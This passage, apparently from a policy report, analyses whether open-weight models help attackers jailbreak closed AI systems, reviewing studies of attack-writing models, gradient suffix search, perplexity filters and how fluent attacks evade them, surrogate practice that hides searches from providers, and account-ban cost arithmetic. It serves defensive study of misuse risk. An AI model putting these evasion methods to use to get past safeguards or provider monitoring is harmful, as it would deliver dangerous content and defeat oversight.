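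The closed writers were effective against the models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, about as often as expert humans did. o3 was the best writer against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 60.5%, though some older attack methods did better. These rates allow up to 90 conversations per request, with up to ten using the writer's own ideas and then up to ten for each of eight strategies written by people.

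Closed models can also be used to jailbreak copies of themselves. When Kritz and colleagues tested this, they found that success rates had risen over the preceding 12 months for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The method gives attackers a way around a model's safeguards if the model refuses harmful requests more firmly than requests to write jailbreaks. Companies could close that gap with training or classifiers, and some may have done so since 2025.

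### Open and closed writers compared

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four attack writers: the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, and the closed models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini. All four are reasoning models, which plan in text that the target doesn't see. Each received one set of instructions and then talked to the target for ten turns without further help.

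The test used nine target models and 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, which meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as a success.

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received a 5 at least once across the 36 pairings of a writer with a target. With ten replies per conversation, each request had about 360 chances to succeed, so the rate is a poor measure of how often one writer jailbreaks one target. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the share of individual replies that scored 5 ranged from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

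The table shows how often at least one of the four writers succeeded against seven of the targets.

| Target | Access | Requests with a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | open | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | closed | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | closed | 2.9% |

The conversations clearly helped. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave answers that scored 5 to only about 4% of them. But Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to only two of the 70 requests across its conversations with all four writers. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts, which their results support for most of the targets but not for Claude 4 Sonnet.

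Across all targets, the open-weight writers DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B succeeded on 90% and 12.9% of the requests, and the closed writers Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 87.1% and 71.4%. The best open writer beat the best closed one by two requests out of 70, so this test is no reason to prefer either kind.

Qwen3 failed largely because it told the target about its tactics or confused its role and began steering the conversation towards safe topics. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem in Kritz and colleagues' test but did best in this one, which suggests that the instructions matter a lot. It tended to withdraw after getting a harmful answer, partly because of its own refusals. An attacker could remove those refusals, so DeepSeek-R1's score may understate what an altered version could do.

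### When the target is more capable than the writer

Hofer and colleagues ran the same TAP attacks with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as writers. The table gives the share of prompt injections that worked.

| Target and type of attack | GPT-5-mini as writer | GPT-5 as writer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, text for one task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal text | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, text for one task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
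| GPT-5, universal text | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger writer helped most with universal attacks, where one text has to work on many tasks. On GPT-5, it raised the success rate almost twelvefold. Hofer and colleagues found that the weaker writer settled on attacks that worked for individual tasks but didn't carry over to others. GPT-5-mini also refused more often, so ability explains only part of the difference.

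Panfilov and colleagues separated the two by removing every writer's refusals. They ran four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 pairs of writer and target. The writers were all open models, and the 29 targets included both open models and closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An attack counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

More capable writers still did better. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If *a* is the writer's share of correct answers and *t* the target's, the capability gap is

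$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and for the typical target, the success rate follows

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

If a target answers 80% of the exam correctly, a writer that also scores 80% would succeed on about 31% of the requests. A writer that scores 62%, roughly the best score among the writers in the study, would succeed on about 9%, and one that scores 90% would succeed on about 65%.

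If the formula holds, each stronger open model makes existing closed models easier to attack, and Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed models after such a release. A more capable closed model has the same effect if it will write attacks. As long as the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones, an attacker who can get one of them to write attacks has a better writer than any open model.

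The formula works less well where companies have invested heavily in safety. Four early Llama models resisted attacks written by far more capable models. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama models' safety training was unusually strict, and Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless questions too. Results from the public competition run by UK AISI and Gray Swan also showed only a weak link between a model's capability and its robustness. But people wrote the attacks in that competition, and the models probably differed less in capability than Panfilov and colleagues' targets, which ranged from small open models to o3.

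The exam score is also a rough measure of skill at writing attacks. The writers' success rates correlated most strongly with scores on the exam's social-science sections, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge in writing attacks. An attacker could train a model to be more persuasive without raising its overall score much.

### Can a small model do it?

In *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write jailbreaks that, at 109 million parameters, is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. They first trained a larger Llama model on harmful requests combined with ten effective templates. They then trained the small model to match the larger one's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for prompts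 that got past the target's safeguards, drew out a harmful answer and differed from its earlier prompts.

On one set of requests, the small model succeeded 63.0% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 54.5% for its teacher. Picking existing templates at random succeeded 23.7% of the time, so the templates account for a good part of the result. The only closed targets in the main comparisons were GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The paper also reports that the attack uses under 12 megabytes of memory, which can't be right for a model of this size because the weights alone would take 109 megabytes at one byte per parameter.

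Newer work suggests that a good search program can compensate for a small attack-writing model. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes a program that tracks the state of the conversation, reuses tactics that have worked and backtracks when it gets stuck. It succeeded 76% of the time when Qwen3-8B wrote the attacks, and 65% with a version less than a tenth as large. The targets had added protection and included some closed models, but most of the targets with separately reported results were open models of modest size.

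The clearest evidence on recent closed models comes from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, who also used Qwen3-8B to write the attacks. Its conversations mostly worked on GPT-5, so a small writer can be enough to get ordinary harmful requests past that model. They mostly failed on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, though Qwen3-8B couldn't adapt them to the new target.

In Kritz and colleagues' tests, no model wrote a useful attack in its first round, before it had received any response from the target. Even a capable model would therefore have difficulty against a classifier that blocks attacks without giving any other feedback.

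### Training a writer

Training a model to write attacks may make it a stronger attacker than prompting alone. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained together with a varied group of target models, using reinforcement learning. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, mostly prompt injections, and the targets were rewarded for resisting them and completing their original tasks. On scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on, GPT-Red found more working attacks than either human red-teamers or GPT-5.5, which was given instructions but not this training.

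Few attackers could train a model like GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues report that its training used computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red could also query its targets during training and sometimes received their token probabilities. OpenAI has used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks, so defenders benefited first.

Smaller training efforts are feasible, as Transluce's trained agents showed, but training can make an attack-writing model repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes how to train an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters against a small open target. In a related experiment, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much of the untrained attack-writing model's variety remained after twelve rounds. The model kept 89% of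 its variety when the target learned alongside it, but only 50% when the target was fixed. Someone who trains against a downloaded model without updating it is using a fixed target. The resulting attacks may resemble one another, which would make them easier for a company to block as a group once it has seen a few.

### What an open writer adds

Open weights add little for an attacker who only needs a model to follow instructions. Closed models have done the same job about as well, and the attacker needs just one that complies. Using an open model to write attacks avoids refusals, but the saving is limited. If refusals spoil 23% of searches, as they did with GPT-5-mini after the countermeasures, and the attacker has to rerun those, avoiding refusals cuts the total amount of searching by at most about 23%. A weaker writer can easily add more searching than that, especially for universal attacks.

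Privacy matters more to attackers if the companies that host capable models watch for people writing jailbreaks. Attackers who write jailbreaks with an open-weight model they run themselves avoid that monitoring, although their attempts still reach the target's provider. Open models would also become more useful to attackers if every leading company made its models reliably refuse to write jailbreaks, because attackers without one would have to jailbreak the writer before the target.

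The strongest argument that open models help attackers is that attackers can train them. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals, reward it for successful attacks and keep the resulting model. Attackers can't directly alter a closed model's weights, and any training a provider offers runs on the provider's own servers. It is unclear how much training an open model helps against the best-defended models of 2026, since Transluce tested its trained agents on models from 2025.

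## What each route shows to the provider

An attacker who writes and tests jailbreaks on open models still has to send the finished attack to the closed one. The closed model's provider can see how many prompts arrive, how many its classifiers flag, what the text looks like and whether several accounts seem to belong to the same person. How much this reveals depends mainly on whether the attacker searched for the jailbreak on open models or on the closed one.

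### How much of the attack reaches the company

Query-only search against a strong classifier exposes the most activity to the provider of any route. UK AISI's search sent Anthropic 660,000 queries, all of which the company could log.

People working by hand send far fewer prompts. Participants in Anthropic's public demo held more than 300,000 chats in about 3,700 hours, or roughly 80 an hour. At that pace, the 7-hour biological jailbreak by UK AISI's expert would have taken under 600 chats. Bounty hunters reported spending 27 hours per universal jailbreak against Anthropic's oldest design, which would have taken about 2,200 chats. These estimates are rough because experts may work faster or slower than the demo's participants.

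Gradient search on open models can involve nearly as many trials as UK AISI's search, and the company sees none of them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that the search by Zou and colleagues took 513,000 model evaluations on two open models. The company does see the replay, but it can be short. The conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues practised on gpt-oss-120B needed about 1.4 attempts per success on GPT-5 and nearly six on Claude Opus 4.7.

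Some work with a surrogate is more visible to the provider. Angell and colleagues retrained surrogates on the answers of open models. Doing the same with a closed model would leave tens of thousands of harmless questions in the provider's logs.

### Perplexity and the filters built on it

A single prompt can also give an attack away if the text looks odd. The token strings that GCG produces look like nonsense to a person, and perplexity measures this. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

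$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary English scores low because earlier words make later ones fairly predictable. GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the target reply, and nothing in its loss rewards natural text, so its suffixes are full of improbable tokens.

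In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. GCG prompts are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in their test but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

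Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests. They also tried a windowed filter, which scores ten tokens at a time so that a short burst of nonsense stands out in a long prompt. Almost no GCG prompts passed either filter. When they changed GCG's loss to favour low perplexity as well, it was hard to achieve both aims. With the heaviest weight on low perplexity at which the attack still worked, only 20% of the prompts passed the windowed filter.

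The windowed version of the filter also flagged about 9% of harmless prompts on average, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that rejects every prompt it flags. They suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences or using them to help identify malicious users.

More fluent attacks soon weakened this defence. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that suffixes optimized with the filter in mind had a lower perplexity than natural prompts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested an attack called BEAST, which raised the maximum perplexity of only 2 of 21 texts, and concluded that perplexity filtering isn't practical on its own. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google reported that the filter worked extremely well on prompt injections made of unreadable strings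 and poorly on readable ones. By then many jailbreak methods favoured fluent text, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) describe a newer detector in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. It tracks how uncertain a model is about the next token at each point in the user's text. The detector uses the fixed system prompt as a baseline and responds when uncertainty keeps drifting upward, but not to isolated spikes. Because it targets optimized suffixes, it may not help against a conversation written by a person or a language model.

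Du, Fang and colleagues (*TrapSuffix*, 2026) trained open models so that a suffix search run against them either stalls or produces a suffix with recognizable tokens. They could trace 87.9% of the attacks on average. But those tokens appear because the attacker searches on the trapped model. There is no reason to expect them in a suffix found on another open model, so a company that built such traps into a closed model would probably miss attacks replayed from other models.

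### Monitoring many prompts and accounts together

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss patterns that are obvious across thousands of exchanges. UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which combines traffic from many interactions and so could pick out an account that sends hundreds of blocked prompts, each slightly different from the last.

Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, along with classifiers and safety training. Offline monitoring examines conversations after they happen, so it can find misuse that the classifiers missed.

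The most detailed public account of such monitoring, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), concerns a different kind of abuse. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting training data from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The company traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A typical prompt looked harmless on its own, but Anthropic recognized the pattern when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times.

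The smallest of the three campaigns, DeepSeek's, involved just over 150,000 exchanges, less than a quarter of the number of queries in UK AISI's search. Anthropic can therefore detect a campaign of that size even without harmful content to flag, though it may not detect one in time. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but that campaign had more than 13 million exchanges. No one outside the company can tell how many campaigns it missed.

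Anthropic's help pages list repeated violations of its usage policy among the reasons for banning an account, and users can appeal. OpenAI closes linked accounts together. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts behind a Russian influence operation and others behind an Iranian one. OpenAI also shared information about both with the authorities, according to the article, so an attacker who gets caught may be reported as well as banned.

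Identity checks make a banned account harder to replace. Anthropic had begun asking some Claude users for government identification by April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a physical photo ID and a live selfie when someone uses certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. The company says it is rolling this out for a few uses, so many accounts probably never face a check.

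### How many accounts a search would use up

A simple calculation shows what account bans could do to a query-only search. Suppose the search needs *N* queries, the classifiers flag a share *f* of them, and the company closes an account after *B* flags. The attacker then needs about

$$A = \frac{f N}{B}$$

accounts. UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers gives *N* = 660,000. The other two numbers are assumptions. If the classifiers flag half of the queries and the company bans an account after 100 flags, the search uses up 3,300 accounts, each of which lasts for 200 queries. Even at one dollar per account, replacing them would cost ten times as much as the roughly $330 that UK AISI's search cost to run.

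The table applies the same assumptions to other routes and ban thresholds, rounding up to whole accounts.

| Route | Prompts the company sees | Accounts, ban after 10 flags | Accounts, ban after 100 flags | Accounts, ban after 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only search, Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | 33,000 | 3,300 | 330 |
| Jailbreak written by hand in 27 hours | about 2,200 | 110 | 11 | 2 |
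| Replay of a practised conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 | about 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two routes in the table give the attacker universal jailbreaks for questions about biological or similar weapons, while each of the six replayed prompts gives one answer, often to a less serious request.

A company that cuts its threshold by a factor of ten makes the attacker find ten times as many accounts, but it also bans more innocent users. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000 (another assumption), someone who sends 10,000 harmless prompts will get ten flags on average. A limit of ten would then ban about half of these users, and a limit of 100 almost none. Anthropic widened the "safety margin" of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so they block more harmless requests than those of earlier models, and each flag is weaker evidence against the user.

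Needing 3,300 accounts would stop most individuals, but not every organisation. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The formula also assumes that the company judges each account separately. If the company recognized the whole group after banning its first 50 accounts, the search would end after 10,000 queries, about 1.5% of the number it needs. In this example, linking accounts does far more to stop the attacker than lowering the threshold from 100 to 10, and it doesn't require the company to ban users over a few flags.

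### How much the silence is worth

Marginal uplift depends partly on the attacker's risk of getting caught, so an open model can add uplift by hiding the search from the provider, even if it doesn't lead to a better attack. Hiding the search may be the largest advantage of a surrogate. Practicing on gpt-oss-120B didn't seem to produce better attacks on GPT-5 or save much in fees.

Practising on an open-weight model made a much bigger difference to how much the provider would see. If half of all attempts were flagged and accounts were banned after 100 flags, a direct search of up to 5,000 attempts would use up to 25 accounts. Replaying practised conversations until each of the 50 requests succeeded would take about 70 prompts, which a single account could send.

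This advantage is only useful if the replay works, and the replay still meets the closed system's own classifiers, which the surrogate lacks.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) shows that a classifier can block many attacks even when the prompt looks natural. A perplexity filter stopped GCG suffixes, which had a perplexity of nearly 30,000, but missed the paper's more fluent ones. The paper then tested Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, on the replies of 13 models. The success rate of GCG fell from 64.7% to 8.5%, and that of the paper's most successful method from 76.9% to 17.5%. Llama Guard blocked about the same share of replies for each method because it reacted to the harmful content of the reply, not the style of the prompt. Fluency would therefore not help an attack from a surrogate get past this kind of classifier.

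Stronger classifiers have held up better still. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) knew of no attack developed on a surrogate that had produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against Anthropic's classifiers or OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Someone may have found one and kept it secret, but there is no published evidence that private practice on a surrogate is enough to produce one.

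If the replay fails, the attacker has to query the closed model to improve the attack, and the flags begin to accumulate. A surrogate may still shorten that search by supplying a good starting point, but by how much is unknown.

How much an attacker gains by hiding the search from the provider therefore depends on the target. A direct search against the strongest classifiers is very visible, so hiding it would help a lot, but surrogates have the poorest record there. Weakly defended models are easier to break with a replayed attack, but a direct search on them can be so short that there is little to hide. For example, PAIR needed fewer than twenty queries per request against the models of 2023. Hiding the search by using a surrogate is most useful between these extremes, such as when someone wants answers to many ordinary harmful requests from GPT-5.

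Using an open model hides only the development of the attack. The company that runs the closed model still has a record of every harmful answer the attacker gets from it, and offline monitoring may find those answers for as long as the company keeps its records. By then, an attacker who needed only one answer may have used it, but repeated use of the same jailbreak gives the company more chances to notice.

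## The routes compared in success and cost

Hiding a search helps an attacker only if the attack works and is worth the expense. The table shows results from studies of each route on closed models. The routes in the first four rows don't require open weights. The skill ratings are rough estimates based on what each study's set-up required.

| Route and study | Access needed | Success | Money or hours | Skill | What the provider sees | How firm |
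|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixes of public techniques (Timm and colleagues) | Account | Universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks: Grok 4.5, 63; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 0 | $58, $278 and over $14,200 per universal jailbreak | Low with the toolkit, high to build it | Hundreds to thousands of prompts per jailbreak on the weak models | Good for ranking models, rough on price |
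| Search that learns only from blocks (UK AISI) | Many accounts | Average score of 25.5% past Anthropic's classifiers and 75.6% past OpenAI's | $330 and $210, plus months of expert work | Very high | 660,000 and 800,000 queries | Shows it can work, but on accounts exempt from bans |
| Query search with a hosted attack writer, TAP (Hofer and colleagues) | Accounts with writer and target | 4.5% on GPT-5 | 0.6 hours per run, plus fees | Moderate | Up to about 100 prompts per run | Reliable scoring, but prompt injections only |
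| Writing by hand (UK AISI; Cunningham and colleagues) | Account | Universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5; none for Anthropic's production classifiers in a bounty | 6 hours for GPT-5.5 | High | Hundreds to thousands of chats | Few experts, some self-reported hours |
| Replayed gradient strings (Hofer and colleagues) | Open weights, graphics card, account | Under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5 hours per search | Moderate | Few prompts, odd-looking text | Reliable scoring, but one small surrogate and prompt injections only |
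| Replayed worded attacks (Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues) | Open model, account | 70% on GPT-5, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 100 private attempts per request | Moderate | About 1.4 to 6 prompts per success | 40 conversations, one automated judge |
| Reasoning models as attack writers, two open and two closed (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Writer model, account | 34.3% on o4-mini, 2.9% on Claude 4 Sonnet, all four writers combined | No price given | Low | Ten messages per conversation | Older targets, best of many tries |

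### Why the rows don't compare directly

Four rows involve GPT-5 or its input classifier, and their figures range from under 2% to 75.6%. The two lowest figures come from prompt injections, which a program scored. The 70% figure comes from a mixed set of harmful requests, and a language model judged the replies. The 75.6% figure is a score for technical detail in answers about biology. Most of the spread could come from these differences in task and scoring.

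Success rates depend on the number of tries as much as on the task. Hofer and colleagues report that their universal TAP attacks worked 4.7% of the time on GPT-5. They also ran each search four times and counted the task pairs on which at least one attempt worked, which gave 30% for the same attack on the same model. The rates from Hagendorff and colleagues also count success on at least one of several attempts, while those from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues count each conversation once.

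The cost and time figures also leave out different things. FAR.AI's $58 excludes the toolkit, UK AISI's $330 excludes months of development, and the bounty hunters' hours exclude the time of participants who failed. Studies that test several attacks under the same rules avoid some of these problems.

### Four kinds of attacker against published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The attacks used gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

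Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attacks they expected to work best. They used the language-model search and human competitors on the same eight defences, reinforcement learning on the other four, and gradient search on only one of those four, a protective prompt meant to stop jailbreaks. Against that prompt, gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. This is the study's only direct comparison involving gradient search, and it gives no sign that gradients add anything. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

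The language-model search succeeded in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the defence. On a selected set of scenarios that human competitors also attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the best results of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

These rates are a poor guide to what an attack costs, because the study deliberately put no limit on computing power. The reinforcement-learning attack made 160 tries per request, in 32 sessions of five. When the search-based attack targeted a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score, which a company can withhold. Most of the defences were research prototypes, although one filter, Model Armor, is a Google product.

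Open weights matter here mainly for reinforcement learning, because the attacker has to change the weights of the model that writes the attacks. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights. Nasr and colleagues trained a closed model that had no safety training, which outsiders could not have obtained. Someone outside the big AI companies would probably start from an open-weight model.

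### Measuring attacks by computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared attacks by how much computation they use. They counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens of text takes about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. For a target with 8 billion parameters and a reply of 250 tokens, that comes to 4 trillion operations, or 4 teraFLOPs. An attack that fills in a ready-made template needs one such reply per try, plus a judge to score it. One step of GCG, the gradient search, tests 128 candidate prompts and calculates a gradient worth about three more. With prompts of 100 tokens, that takes about 210 teraFLOPs.

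Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests. The table shows the average computation per request, in teraFLOPs, that each attack had used by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests.

| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, fully trained | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
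| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | never reached half |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Templates were the cheapest attack on every target, and the gap widened with model size. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one raised the cost of templates less than threefold but that of GCG 20-fold, so gradient search on a larger surrogate costs an attacker much more. Extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate against Qwen3 from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

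The GCG results come from unusually short searches of ten steps, whereas Hofer and colleagues ran 800. Ten steps can replace at most half of the 20 placeholder tokens that the search starts with. The compute totals are also rough. By the paper's own formula and average text lengths, a single call to its judge model would take about 32 teraFLOPs. Several totals in the table are lower than that, even though those totals are supposed to include at least one call.

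Ehghaghi and colleagues also replayed GCG suffixes on Qwen3-8B, an open model that stood in for a closed one. The suffixes worked on 15% of the requests. The paper's description of the experiment lists a Tulu 3 model as the surrogate, but its results list the smallest Qwen2.5 model. If the surrogate was the Qwen2.5 model, it came from the same company as the target, which may have made transfer easier. The target also had no classifiers around it.

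This computation is cheap. Running GCG on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most three minutes per request. The other two attacks each took half an hour to an hour for all 200. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, even GCG costs no more than 10 cents per request on models of this size. The attacker's time, the fees for the closed model and the risk of losing accounts are likely to matter more.

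### A study that ranks the attacks differently

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues reached a different ranking in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They compared five attacks by success, computation and how natural the text looks. They measured naturalness by counting how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion-token collection. A filter then rejected any prompt containing an eight-token stretch less probable than a threshold, which they set to let 99.9% of ordinary text through. They adapted each attack to get past this filter and tested it on ten open models, all with the same protective system prompt.

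The most successful attack ran a random search over tokens inside a human-written template. It succeeded 89% of the time on average without the filter for odd text and 82% with it. GCG succeeded 28% and 24% of the time, and PAIR 13% in both cases. The filter therefore reduced success only slightly when attackers had planned for it.

*Risk Under Pressure*, by Ehghaghi and colleagues, found that PAIR beat GCG on nearly every model tested, but in this study PAIR did worse than GCG on average. The model that writes PAIR's prompts doesn't explain the reversal, because it was larger in this study. More likely causes are the protective prompt, the different set of target models and the short GCG searches in *Risk Under Pressure*. A ranking of attack methods from one set of small open models may therefore not hold for another set, let alone for closed products.

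A good template was valuable in both studies. Ready-made templates were the cheapest attack in one, and a template combined with random search was the most successful in the other. People can write templates without open weights, but the random search needs token probabilities. If a provider withholds them, the attacker would have to run the search on an open surrogate model.

### Hours per success on GPT-5

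The results from Hofer and colleagues allow a rough comparison of search time on a closed model. If a run takes *h* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, and runs are independent, the expected time per success is

$$T = \frac{h}{p}$$

With gradient strings replayed on GPT-5, each run takes 1.5 hours and fewer than 1% of runs succeed, so *T*, the expected time per success, is more than 150 hours. With TAP, a query search method, each run takes 0.6 hours and 4.5% succeed, so *T* is about 13 hours. On these figures, query search is more than ten times as fast.

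Reusing one attack across many tasks changes the hours per success but not the ranking of the routes. A universal TAP search takes 2.4 hours and produces text that works on 4.7% of tasks. Used once on each of the 80 task pairs in the test, that text would succeed about 3.8 times, or once per 0.6 hours of searching. A universal gradient search takes 21.9 hours and would succeed less than once over the same 80 pairs, so each success would take more than 27 hours of searching.

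The timings are the weak point of the calculation, because Hofer and colleagues give only one average per method, covering both GPT-5 and the small open model they also attacked. TAP stops as soon as its judge rates an attempt as successful, which probably happens sooner on the weaker model, so a run against GPT-5 may well take longer than 0.6 hours. It would have to take nearly seven hours for TAP to lose its time advantage.

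API fees could narrow the gap much more. A TAP run with the study's settings can produce about 100 candidate attacks. Each candidate needs one call to GPT-5 to write it, at least one to GPT-5 as the target, and one to GPT-5-mini to judge the result. At a success rate of 4.5%, an attacker needs about 22 runs, or up to 2,200 candidates. Renting a graphics card for 150 hours at an assumed $3 an hour costs $450. TAP would cost the same if each candidate cost about 20 cents, which is plausible for an agent that reads long documents and reasons before it acts. Query search therefore saves time but may not save much money.

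The formula also treats all tasks as equally vulnerable. Single-task TAP broke only about 14% of the task pairs on GPT-5 with four searches per pair, and some of the rest may never break, no matter how long the attacker tries.

### Uplift on weak and strong targets

Marginal uplift, the most that open weights can save an attacker, depends on the target and on what the attacker can already do.

Open models give both experts and beginners little uplift against a weakly defended target such as Grok 4.5. By FAR.AI's second price, an attacker with its toolkit pays about $102 for a universal jailbreak in the chemical domain, so an open model can save them at most that much. Someone without the toolkit faces a higher price, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some of the jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. An expert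 doesn't need the toolkit. A jailbreak that takes them 10 to 30 minutes by hand costs $33 to $100 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. A beginner can use a closed model instead of an open one, since Grok 3 Mini wrote attacks about as well as the open DeepSeek-R1 in tests by Hagendorff and colleagues.

Uplift could be much larger against Anthropic's production classifiers. The bounty results suggest that participants would need at least 580 hours per universal jailbreak, or $29,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. If practice on an open model saved a quarter of those hours, uplift would be about $7,000. But nobody has shown that it saves any. On the published evidence, the cheapest known route is therefore the same with or without open weights and uplift is zero, though private results could change that.

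An open model makes the clearest difference in between, for instance when a moderately skilled attacker wants GPT-5 to answer 50 ordinary harmful requests. Let *a* be what losing one account costs the attacker. On the assumptions used earlier, a direct search would take up to $500 in fees and 25 accounts. Practising on gpt-oss-120B instead would take perhaps $100 in rented hardware (an assumption), $7 in fees for about 70 prompts, and at most one account. Uplift is then at most

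$$U \approx (500 + 25a) - (107 + a) = 393 + 24a$$

If accounts cost a dollar each, the figure is about $420. If each lost account costs the attacker $100, because of identity checks or the risk of being reported to the police, it is about $2,800. An expert would gain less, because writing one reusable template by hand might take three hours, or $600 at the same hourly rate.

Attackers who don't need a particular model can also save money by switching models. Timm and colleagues warn that someone who fails against one company's safeguards can try other models until one gives way. Spending $29,000 on Claude makes sense only if its answers are worth that much more than the ones Grok 4.5 provides for about $100. Other attackers need to pay only what it costs to jailbreak the capable closed model with the weakest safeguards, and open weights can lower that cost very little.

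A well-funded group trying to jailbreak one strongly defended model could instead train an open model to write attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with a closed one. The trained model might find jailbreaks that the group's staff and a standard search program would both miss. Nasr and colleagues tested mostly research defences and gave the attacker more feedback than the strongest commercial classifiers do, so their results don't show how much such a group would gain.

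## What real misusers have been seen to do

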